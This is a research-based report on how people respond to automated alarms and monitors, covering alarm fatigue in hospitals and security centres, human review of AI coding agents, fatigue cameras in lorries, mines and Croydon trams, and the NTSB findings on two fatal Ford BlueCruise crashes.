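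The same distinction applies to overload. A classifier may correctly detect that a controller's workload is high when the controller is coping and needs no help, and the controller will see that as another useless alert.

### Compliance and reliance

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is not acting, or not checking, while there is no alert. A sensible person's compliance should depend on how many alerts are true, and their reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong.

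In the example shift with 480 one-minute windows, only 32% of the alerts were true, but 410.4 of the 412.8 silent minutes (99.4%) were free of overload. An operator who learns from experience should therefore come to doubt the alerts and trust the silence. Much of that trust is unjustified, since a broken monitor that never sounded would still be right in 95% of minutes. The trust is also hard to correct because a miss may go unnoticed, whereas anyone who checks a false alarm can see that it was false.

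Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it, or to miss what the system doesn't flag. Both errors occur in experiments with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspected cancers on medical images. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants reported more nonexistent cancers when the software's cue was wrong than when they had no cue. In *The message matters*, participants missed more cancers when the software recommended "No Recall" than when it recommended a recall.

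Following wrong alerts may seem incompatible with losing faith in alerts. In fact the same people can do both.

### False alarms against misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid, and another had a voice alert that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, while the other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

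| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were true | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were correct | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Seconds to respond when a true alert sounded | 0.91 (no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from non-failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The group whose aid gave false alarms responded to true alerts more slowly than people with no aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alerts, which is the automation-bias error. The group whose aid missed events responded at once to its voice alerts and kept watching the gauge when it was silent. They went along with the aid in only 5% of the cases when it was wrongly silent.

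Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, perhaps because people stop trusting the aid altogether. The false-alarm aid was never wrong when it was silent, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. Yet their joystick errors during the silence averaged 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, and each group had eight people or fewer. Dixon and colleagues also consider another explanation, that participants may have checked the gauge early because they expected an alert, which came in 72 of the 80 trials.

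Participants stayed watchful because they had been told to expect misses, which may be the most important detail for operator monitoring. Nobody can give a controller a precise warning of this kind, because nobody knows which overloaded minutes a classifier will miss on a new person.

Later results are less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. The paper also cites a simulator study in which false alarms helped somewhat, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

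### How reliable an aid must be

The best-known estimate of how reliable an imperfect aid must be to help its users is 70%, from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the review's method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, and scored each from −2 (harmful) to 2 (helpful). They then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, which is the share of its judgements that were correct, counting both alerts and silences. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

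Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of a score. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at 65% reliability, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm. Both came from the same research group, and one was the gauge experiment above. Without those two, there is no crossing point to estimate. More reliable aids do help more, but the specific figure of 70% is much less certain. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, for example, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's detection.

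Reliability is also the wrong measure for rare states. The example classifier is right in 432 of 480 minutes, which makes it 90% reliable, although two in three of its alerts are false. The broken monitor that never sounds scores 95%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem in real software that predicts when aircraft will come too close. The software passed the 65% threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed when they counted none of them. A vendor's report that a workload monitor is "90% reliable" therefore doesn't show that anyone will be better off using it.

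### Nurses who answer slowly, and selectively

After many false or irrelevant alarms, staff stop noticing or answering them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at a prestigious American hospital. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours to see whether the effect shows up in ordinary work. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there. They also counted the non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

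| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses clearly responded more slowly after more false alarms. On the ward, the median response time fell in the group with the most false alarms, and the delay appeared only among the slower responses. A quarter of all alarms in that group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were, so nurses with several needy patients may have been slow because they were overloaded rather than because they disbelieved the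 alarms. Most likely both play a part, but this study design cannot separate them.

A larger study at the same hospital suggests that frequent false alarms don't make nurses slow to respond to every alarm. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that under 1% of alarms were actionable and that responses took over ten minutes on average. But nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms among the 11,745 in about a minute, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* adds that nurses responded faster when they were early in a shift, when they had only one patient, and when an earlier alarm had needed action.

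Nurses mostly judge well which alarms need a response. Walking to every bedside when one alarm in a hundred matters would itself be unsafe, because other patients would wait. Nurses can judge an alarm by its type and what they know of the patient. An alert that reads "workload high" provides much less information.

### Analysts who are right without knowing why

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre on six cases built from real alarms. The analysts decided whether each case was a true security problem and explained why. They were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain correctly.

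The 83% score is less impressive than it looks. At least four of the six cases were harmless, including a scheduled scan by the company's own equipment and a client on an unstable wireless network, so an analyst who dismissed all six would have scored at least 67%. An analyst who is right for the wrong reason may have learned only that alerts of this kind are usually harmless, an assumption that fails when an attacker triggers one.

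In 2013, frequent false alarms led staff at the American retailer Target to ignore a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a newly installed tool detected the malware that was stealing customers' card data, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off, also because of frequent false alarms. Such caution is common, because security centres with many false alarms don't want automatic decisions that might disrupt the business.

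### People who supervise AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself and returns the result, are mainly at risk of the other error, missing a problem that nothing has flagged. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, in another third it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a silent defect that passed them. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

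Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, so they would have looked busy and conscientious to an observer. But they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, for example by including a refund in a test when the code mishandled refunds, and they misread that evidence in five of those.

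A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six participants. Feedback may help more, since the share of defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first three tasks, though practice may explain part of the gain.

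Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded gaze, heart rate and breathing to look for a sign that someone had stopped evaluating. The heart and breathing measures did not differ between the defects people fixed and those they missed, and gaze gave no dependable marker. People did spend longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes), but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A monitor using these sensors would therefore have had little basis for warning supervisors that their oversight was slipping.

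### Graded alarms, fewer alarms, and evidence

A likelihood alarm shows how probable an event is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Suppose the 67 alerts in the example shift came in two colours, and 14 of the 20 red ones were true. Red alerts would then be 70% true and worth acting on. Only 16% of the 47 amber alerts would be true, so operators would soon learn to skip them, even though they would include about a third of the overloaded minutes the classifier caught. Grading helps direct operators' attention, but it gives the classifier no new information for detecting overload.

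People also make poor use of an aid's estimates of its own certainty. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a fairly accurate aid gave each participant a judgement and an estimate of how certain it was. Participants' performance was close to that predicted by the least efficient models of how someone might combine the aid's information with their own. Pairs of people working together combined their information far better.

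The alternative is to cut the number of alarms, but small cuts make little noticeable difference. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that alarms in one intensive care unit fell from 64,500 to 49,319 after new default settings and staff training, but this was not enough. If 1% of alarms are actionable and a quarter of all alarms are removed, all of them useless, the actionable share rises only to 1.3%, a change no nurse would notice.

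Briefly delaying alarms looks more promising. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed the alarm for every real emergency by half a minute. That delay is more acceptable for a workload monitor than for one that detects incapacitation.

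Analysts ask for alerts that show the evidence behind them. Explanation and context are among the five properties of a good alarm that Alahmadi and colleagues drew from their interviews. But showing the evidence doesn't stop people from following bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed the automation in 68% of the trials in which it was wrong, compared with 85% in an earlier experiment. When people get the advice may matter more. In the cancer-detection experiments, participants missed 21% of cancers when they used the software's cue to confirm their own search and 32% when they used it interactively, though these figures come from separate experiments.

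An overload alert has to give evidence that the operator can check, rather than a rise in frontal theta waves. An example is "three late replies in the last two minutes," which may be more persuasive than any score.

### Telling an overloaded person about the overload

A correct overload alert interrupts an operator who has no attention to spare. The operator must read the alert, judge it and think of a remedy, and the remedy, such as handing over aircraft, is more work. In the example shift, alerts arrive in 21.6 of the 24 overloaded minutes but in only one in ten of the other minutes, so interruptions are most frequent when they do the most harm.

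It is also unclear what an operator learns from a workload alert. Someone who feels overloaded already knows it. Someone who is near the limit but feels fine will probably take the alert for a false alarm, so even true alerts would make operators less likely to respond to later ones. This objection is weaker for drowsiness alerts, since a person may have spare capacity but not notice that they are drifting towards sleep, and for forecasts that arrive while there is still time to plan.

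One way around the problem is to show operators fewer alerts when their estimated workload is high. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for a submarine technician who would monitor the security of nearly a thousand networked devices alongside the combat systems. Their software would estimate workload from data the boat already records, and would count it as high when there were more than 15 tracked vessels, or three manoeuvres in the past hour. The software would then handle low-value alerts itself and show the technician only the riskiest ones.

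Conklin and colleagues have not tested their design, and they call its central claim, that workload data predict how well people review alerts, a hypothesis. The workload estimate measures demands on the whole room rather than the strain on one technician, so the design would sometimes hide alerts from a person with time to read them. An intrusion would also do the most damage at the busiest moments, so the design lowers the threshold for showing alerts whenever the boat's external links are active. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that a technician who sees only what the software selects may start to approve it automatically. They would keep every hidden alert for audit and require the technician to review a sample.

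The other option is to alert someone else, such as a supervisor, who has attention to spare and can look across the room before acting. But a supervisor of ten controllers, each monitored by the example classifier, would receive 672 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or more than one a minute. Two in three would be false, and the supervisor would soon be sorting them as the nurses do.

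## Fatigue cameras in mines, lorries and trams, where a person reviews the alarm

A supervisor who receives more than one alert a minute needs someone to sort them first, and some lorry fleets buy this as a service. The best-documented example is Guardian, a camera system from the Australian company Seeing Machines that is also used on trams in Croydon, south London. It monitors drivers for drowsiness and distraction rather than overload. A reviewer checks a video of each suspected fatigue event before the driver's employer is notified.

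### From the eyelids to the employer

In a lorry, the sequence runs as follows:

1. A dashboard camera films the driver's face under infrared light, which works at night and passes through most sunglasses.
2. Software trained on recordings of more than 500 drowsy drivers follows the eyelids, pupils and head position. It registers a fatigue event when it judges that drowsy eyes have stayed closed for 1.5 seconds.
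3. An alarm sounds in the cab and the seat vibrates.
4. The system sends a short video to a monitoring centre run by Seeing Machines. A trained reviewer watches about three seconds of it, checks the vehicle's speed and location, and decides whether the driver was drowsy.
5. If so, the centre contacts the employer.
6. The employer speaks to the driver and may recommend a break or send a replacement.

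The system warns the driver before anyone has checked the alarm, but a person reviews it before the employer receives a report. This fits the break-even rule, because a false seat vibration only annoys the driver for a moment, while a false report can end their shift.

### How many alarms reviewers reject

Shetty and Kohorst (2019), in *Evaluation of Seeing Machines*, tested Guardian with seven drivers of Canadian log trucks, for four weeks with the alarms off and then four with them on. In the second period, Guardian gave 88 fatigue alarms. Reviewers upheld one and reclassified the other 87 as distraction, because the drivers' eyes were open but not on the road.

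That is a rejection rate of 99%, but 85 of the 88 alarms came from two trucks, so the figure mostly reflects those two. It is also several years old. Seeing Machines (2026) advertises better accuracy in the third generation of Guardian, without an independent measurement to support the claim. An older figure from the company also suggests a high rejection rate, like the Canadian one. In 2017 its website listed 30,000 interventions from more than 2 million detected events, according to the safety magazine SHP. That is at most 1.5%, though the article defines neither term and the other events may not all be rejected fatigue alarms.

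Some of the 87 rejected alarms may still have been useful, because a driver who has been looking down at a phone may need a jolt as much as a drowsy one. But a manager who received 88 reports of fatigue might have sent home drivers who had only been reading the truck's weighing scale. In this trial, the reviewers helped mainly by correcting the alarms' labels.

The drivers heard all 88 alerts. In a later survey, five of them generally rated the system as effective against fatigue and distraction, but said it had not changed their driving, encouraged breaks or improved safety. Three of the five found the alerts distracting.

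### What the employer's involvement added in an Australian fleet

Lenné and Fitzharris (2016), in *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, followed 49 lorries at three South African companies, first without alarms and then with alarms to both driver and employer. Because both kinds of feedback began together, the study could not separate their effects. The same researchers and their colleagues then analysed five years of data from a large Australian freight company, where the two began at different times. The data covered 342 lorries, nearly 80 million kilometres and 1.1 million hours.

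| | Silent recording | Alarm in the cab | Alarm plus report to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with a confirmed fatigue event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Confirmed events per 1,000 hours of driving | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Reduction from the silent period, in a model that allows for hours driven and repeated trips | – | 66% | 94% |

Reviewers checked the events in all three periods, so a change in the number of false alarms does not explain the fall. The result also held for the 16 lorries that took part throughout, with reductions of 69% and 97%.

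The share of trips with any event fell by 86% once the reports to the employer began (first row of the table). The employer gets a call only after a driver has had an event, so the call cannot prevent the first event of that trip. Most of the extra benefit must therefore have come from slower changes, such as better rosters, more sleep before a shift, or drivers stopping earlier because they knew the company would be told. The researchers had no record of what the company did with the reports, so they could not tell which.

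Other causes are also possible, because nobody assigned lorries to the three conditions at random, and management may have changed in other ways over the five years. The company already had a strong safety programme, so a company that only forwards the reports to an inbox may benefit much less.

The study also contains no data on crashes, near-crashes or drifting out of lane. It counted long eye closures, which are dangerous in themselves, since a lorry travelled about 37 metres during an average event in the silent period. Fewer of them should mean fewer crashes. But a driver whom the alarm keeps waking may still close their eyes for just under 1.5 seconds at a time, and the count would then fall faster than the risk. Seeing Machines paid for the research, its staff classified the events, and Lenné had joined the company in 2014. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external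 feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) calls Guardian "proven to reduce fatigue-related driver events by more than 90%". That is a fair description of eye closures in a well-run fleet, but not evidence of a 90% cut in crashes.

### Brain-signal headbands in mines

Drivers of haul trucks, the lorries that carry rock out of open-pit mines, repeat the same slow route for a whole shift. Some mines give them SmartCap, a band with EEG sensors that fits inside a cap or helmet. *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a case study from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes a headband that matches SmartCap but does not name the product. The headband rates alertness from 1 (fully alert) to 5 (clinically asleep). Level 4 is the driver's last chance to act alone, because the employer receives an alarm after two minutes at that level. The display leaves out level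 5 on the grounds that no user will reach it.

The developer's main claim is that the band predicts microsleeps, while a camera can detect them only after the eyes close. EU-OSHA also reports that fatigue incidents fell to almost zero at an Australian mine that made the band compulsory in 83 trucks, but gives no incident counts or comparison group.

The claims made for these products go further than the independent validation supports. EdanSafe's *SmartCap Validation* (2015) announces a successful assessment by the University of Chile, using data that EdanSafe supplied. The researchers compared the band's signals with clinical EEG and looked for the expected daily rhythm in field data. These are sensible checks on a sensor, but they don't test whether an alarm comes before a microsleep in a moving truck. EdanSafe also mentions an earlier assessment by Monash University and two sleep-research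 groups. Even so, Bongers, who worked for SmartCap, wrote in *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies* that external validation was still the main problem with such products. He described adoption as "moderate" and mostly in mining, and user acceptance as the main hurdle. Trials have often been small. The National Mining Association describes one with 20 to 25 operators per shift.

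Drews, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *The Experience and Management of Fatigue*, held focus groups with about 40 haul-truck drivers at two American mines that used an EEG cap and an eye-closure camera. The drivers distrusted both. They called the EEG system a "joke cap" that showed fatigue when they felt wide awake. One driver forgot to take the cap off before sleeping for 20 minutes, and it never sounded. The caps also needed new batteries several times a shift. Still, one driver preferred the cap to a camera "staring at me".

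Opinions like these are hard to weigh. Bongers and Fisher (2016) point out that drivers may praise a device to please management, or criticise it because they fear it will expose a health problem. They write from the vendor's side, but their argument also applies to a vendor's reports of happy drivers. The sleeping driver's complaint is more specific, because it describes a failure a mine could easily test for.

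EEG headbands also give the supervisor less to check than cameras do. A camera alarm comes with a picture of the driver's eyes, but an EEG alarm comes with a number, so the supervisor has to call the driver to learn more. *Predicting Fatigue of Haul Truck Operators Using Reaction Time* (Talebi, Rogers and Drews, 2026) studies a newer kind of wearable monitor, which uses the driver's reaction times and gives supervisors something more concrete.

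### The Sandilands accident

Just after 6 am on 9 November 2016, a tram with 69 passengers overturned on a sharp curve near Sandilands junction in Croydon. Seven people died and 19 were seriously injured. The speed limit on the curve was 20 km/h, and any tram entering it at more than 49 km/h would have overturned. The tram entered at 73 km/h, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017).

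Before the curve, the driver had almost nothing to do for about 49 seconds on a straight section with tunnels. The investigators concluded, with some doubt, that he had most likely lost awareness of the driving task during this period of low workload, and had possibly fallen into a microsleep. As he regained awareness, he may have been confused about where he was and which way he was travelling. Apart from the very early starts, his shifts carried no exceptional risk of fatigue, but he may not have been sleeping enough.

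This was an underload accident. A monitor that measured only task demands would have shown a driver well within his capacity. The tram had a safety device that required him to keep pressing the main control lever, but a driver can do that while inattentive.

The investigators asked tram operators to look for systems that could reliably detect a driver's loss of attention and respond automatically, with an alarm, the brakes or both. They separately recommended automatic speed reduction at dangerous places.

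### A camera with no connection to the brakes

Croydon's trams had Guardian cameras by October 2017, and the drivers' unions objected. BBC News' *Croydon crash* reported Aslef's complaint that nobody had consulted its members about a camera pointed at their faces. The unions also blamed the device for headaches, blurred vision and dry eyes, and about 20 Aslef members raised concerns. Transport for London replied that the device had passed independent tests, and SHP reported that its infrared light was less than 2% of what a person receives from sunlight. The drivers went on strike, and the dispute ended after Public Health England judged the device safe.

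The operator's parent company told Croydon Council that by early 2019 the unions supported Guardian and were suggesting improvements. Seeing Machines now says that drivers see it as a wellbeing tool rather than surveillance. Both companies have an interest in reporting driver support, but by early 2019 the operator had also used Guardian's data to plan a change that drivers would notice, cutting the maximum run of consecutive working days from eight to five.

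Guardian cannot stop a tram, for two reasons given by Stewart (2020) in *RAIB Report*, written for Britain's rail regulator. Guardian has no safety integrity level (SIL), so the operators considered it impossible to certify a braking system that depended on it. They also feared that false alarms would cause sudden braking in the city centre, where a careful driver may look away from the track for some time to watch traffic or pedestrians. Emergency braking after driver errors was already the largest source of harm to passengers on the network.

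The operators instead based automatic braking on speed. Beacons at 13 high-risk places now stop a tram that is going well over the limit, regardless of the driver's state. The rest of the network relies on Guardian warnings, speed alerts and better signs.

Guardian recorded 382 fatigue events in the eleven months to February 2019 and 167 in the ten months to January 2020, after the operator had used Guardian's data to redesign the rosters. The monthly rate fell by about half, and the number of drivers with a repeat event in the same shift fell from 13 to 6. The parent company had told the council of only 16 activations in a year. If both figures are right, "activations" must be a much narrower category than "fatigue events".

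The operator also told the regulator that no safety incident had followed a Guardian alert. This is weak evidence, because most microsleeps end without an accident anyway, and the statement does not cover incidents in which Guardian gave no alert.

Guardian might have prevented the 2016 accident. If the driver's eyes closed in the tunnel, the seat would have shaken after about a second and a half, probably with time left to brake. If he was staring ahead with his eyes open, or was awake but thought he was somewhere else, an alarm triggered by closed eyes would not have helped. The investigators could not tell which of these had happened.

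Regulators and investigators still differ on the best warning device. According to Stewart (2023), in *RAIB Report*, Britain's tramway safety body prefers a device that requires regular actions from the driver and applies the brakes if those actions stop, and most other British networks chose this type. In Australia, *Trams 6008 and 6005 Collision Bourke Street* (Chief Investigator, Transport Safety, 2023) warned that such devices may react too slowly and advised operators to consider fatigue monitoring as well.

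### What a reviewer can see, and how quickly

A reviewer can tell closed eyes from a glance at a phone and see whether the driver has had several events that night, but can't tell from three seconds of video how long the driver has slept, whether an illness is the cause, or whether the driver is fit to continue. The employer has to ask the driver, and the driver's answer may be wrong because people are poor judges of when they are about to fall asleep.

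The reviewer also sees only what the software has flagged. In the example shift used earlier, the classifier gave 21.6 true alerts and 45.6 false ones. Suppose a reviewer passed on 95% of the true alerts and rejected 95% of the false ones. The supervisor would receive 20.5 true alerts and 2.3 false ones, so 90% would be true instead of 32%. But missed minutes would rise from 2.4 to 3.5, because the reviewer would reject about one true alert and could not recover any that the software had missed.

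A reviewer would struggle to reach 95% when judging overload. Anyone can see whether eyes are shut, but a controller with too many aircraft may look much like one who is concentrating. To judge overload usefully, the reviewer would have to know the job, see the traffic display and hear the radio, and would need far longer than three seconds per alert.

Monitoring centres can at least detect when a device has stopped working. On Croydon trams, the data centre alerts the tram control room if Guardian is faulty or someone disables it (Forget, 2017, *Introduction of a fleet wide vigilance system*). Without that check, staff could not tell whether a lack of alarms meant that the driver was alert or that the camera had stopped working.

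A reviewer can stop a tired driver from continuing for another three hours, but only the cab alarm is fast enough to help in an emergency. At 80 km/h a vehicle travels more than a kilometre in the minute that a review and a phone call might take. Croydon's alerts go through a data centre in Arizona before they reach the operator. To prevent an accident like the one at Sandilands, the reviewer, the control room and the driver would all have had to act within 49 seconds. On the Canadian log trucks, managers heard of an event only once the truck was back in mobile range.

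### When an alarm can lead to discipline

Before the accident, some Croydon drivers had braked hard or used the emergency brake at the Sandilands curve because they were going too fast. None told managers, mainly because of some managers' attitudes and fear of the consequences. The company therefore did not know how often drivers braked late there. The London Assembly's transport committee found that a negative corporate culture often keeps the city's bus and tram drivers from being open about the problems they face.

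A camera can detect some of the fatigue that drivers don't report. Around the time that Guardian was recording hundreds of fatigue events in Croydon, the operator knew of only five or six drivers who had reported their own fatigue since the system was installed. But if drivers expect the camera's reports to count against them, they start to change their behaviour to avoid alarms. The American haul-truck drivers found that looking at a side mirror could set off a false alarm, so they avoided looking at their mirrors, even though safe driving requires it. Many also did not know which recorded events would lead to discipline.

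Headbands have the same problem. EU-OSHA reports that some workers refuse to wear them or wear them incorrectly, and that the industry calls the underlying fear "get tired and get fired". The developer urges employers to promise in writing not to use the data against workers, and data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR also restricts its use.

Discipline changes both sides of the break-even calculation. If a confirmed event leads to a conversation and a rest, a driver whose event was confirmed by mistake loses half an hour. If it leads to a warning on file, the mistake does far more harm. Correct reports also become less useful, because a driver who feels sleepy has a reason to keep quiet until their eyes close.

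## The Ford BlueCruise crashes and the limits of driver monitoring

In a private car, only software monitors whether the driver is paying attention, and it can warn only the driver, because there is no employer to call and no reviewer watching the video. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with working driver-monitoring cameras hit stationary vehicles on US highways at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people died.

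Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on mapped motorways. It steers, holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and take over when it fails. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined both crashes. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), is unusually informative about driver monitoring because the cars stored how the software classified each driver in the last five seconds before each crash.

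### How the camera judges attention

The camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Software estimates the position of the head and the direction of the eyes, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the centre screen or a side window. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. When the gaze leaves it, a timer starts, and the warnings escalate:

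1. After 5 seconds, a message appears on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime follows 3 seconds later.
2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
3. If that fails too, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

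A look at the windscreen zone lasting just 0.2 seconds is normally enough to reset the timer.

In BlueCruise's hands-free mode, the camera is the only check on the driver. In its hands-on mode, the car also measures the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Ford did not design the camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature uses the driver's steering to check for drowsiness, so it cannot work while BlueCruise is steering.

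### The last thirty seconds

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford from San Antonio towards Houston, following the car's directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. Investigators never found out why, but its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before the crash, another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it without slowing down, and the Honda's driver died.

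Eight days later, at 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed both other drivers, one of whom was standing in the road. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08.

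| Seconds before impact | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | First eyes-off-road alert | – |
| 26 | – | Only eyes-off-road alert |
| 23 | – | Software registers eyes on the road |
| 8 | Second eyes-off-road alert | – |
| 5 to 0 | Eyes on the centre screen for 4 seconds and on the road for 1; no alert | Gaze classified as on the windscreen throughout; no alert |
| 0.4 | No data stored | Sensors first register the stationary Elantra |
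| 0 | Impact at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | Impact at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |

In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and every glance was long enough to reset the timer. The software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

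In Philadelphia the software also classified the driver as attentive, with high confidence. But a photograph the camera stored from two seconds before the impact shows her upright, facing forward with both eyes open, and holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators never got access to the phone, so they don't know what was on the screen.

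### Why neither car braked

Two systems in each car could have applied the brakes. The first was adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for traffic ahead. Above 65 mph, Ford's version does not respond to a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford set this limit because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and braking for a bridge on a motorway endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the limit.

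The second was automatic emergency braking, which was switched on in both cars. It acts only when the combined radar and camera data reach level 5 on a confidence scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Elantra at confidence 0 when it was about 15 metres away. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at that speed in the dark.

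By the break-even rule, a threshold that misses some real cars may be the right choice if we consider only the brakes. But it relies on the driver to respond to stopped vehicles, so the driver's attention, and therefore the camera that monitors it, matters most where the car's other systems are least capable.

Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to avoid. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly 8 seconds of clear view instead of 5, although a car just ahead of her that swerved around the Elantra may have blocked her view for part of that time. Emergency braking on this model had also done well in tests at about that speed. BlueCruise can adjust its speed to the posted limit, but drivers can leave that feature off or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

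### Sensing, thresholds and the response to a warning

The Philadelphia crash involved a sensing failure. In November 2024, investigators seated a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to the photograph and asked him to look at a series of marked points. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel, the software correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments. When he held a phone there and looked at it, the software classified his gaze as on the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera is on the steering column and can't film what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

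The test used only one man, who was three inches taller than the driver, but it shows that the mistake was possible. In ISO 21448 terms, the camera had a functional insufficiency, and a phone on the wheel was the triggering condition.

Even perfect gaze measurement would not have shown whether the Philadelphia driver was fit to drive. A driver who is drunk or thinking about something else can still look straight ahead. Some drivers see the hazard and still do nothing. The NTSB cites Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who had their eyes on the hazard and their hands on the wheel but expected the car to deal with it.

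The camera worked in San Antonio, recording each look at the centre screen to within a fifth of a second. The failure was in the threshold, because the timer treated a 0.2-second glance as a return to the driving task. People can recognise some hazards that quickly, but mainly when they expect them. Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), also cited by the NTSB, showed people brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. Viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time, and a stopped car on a quiet motorway is rarer than the hazards in that study.

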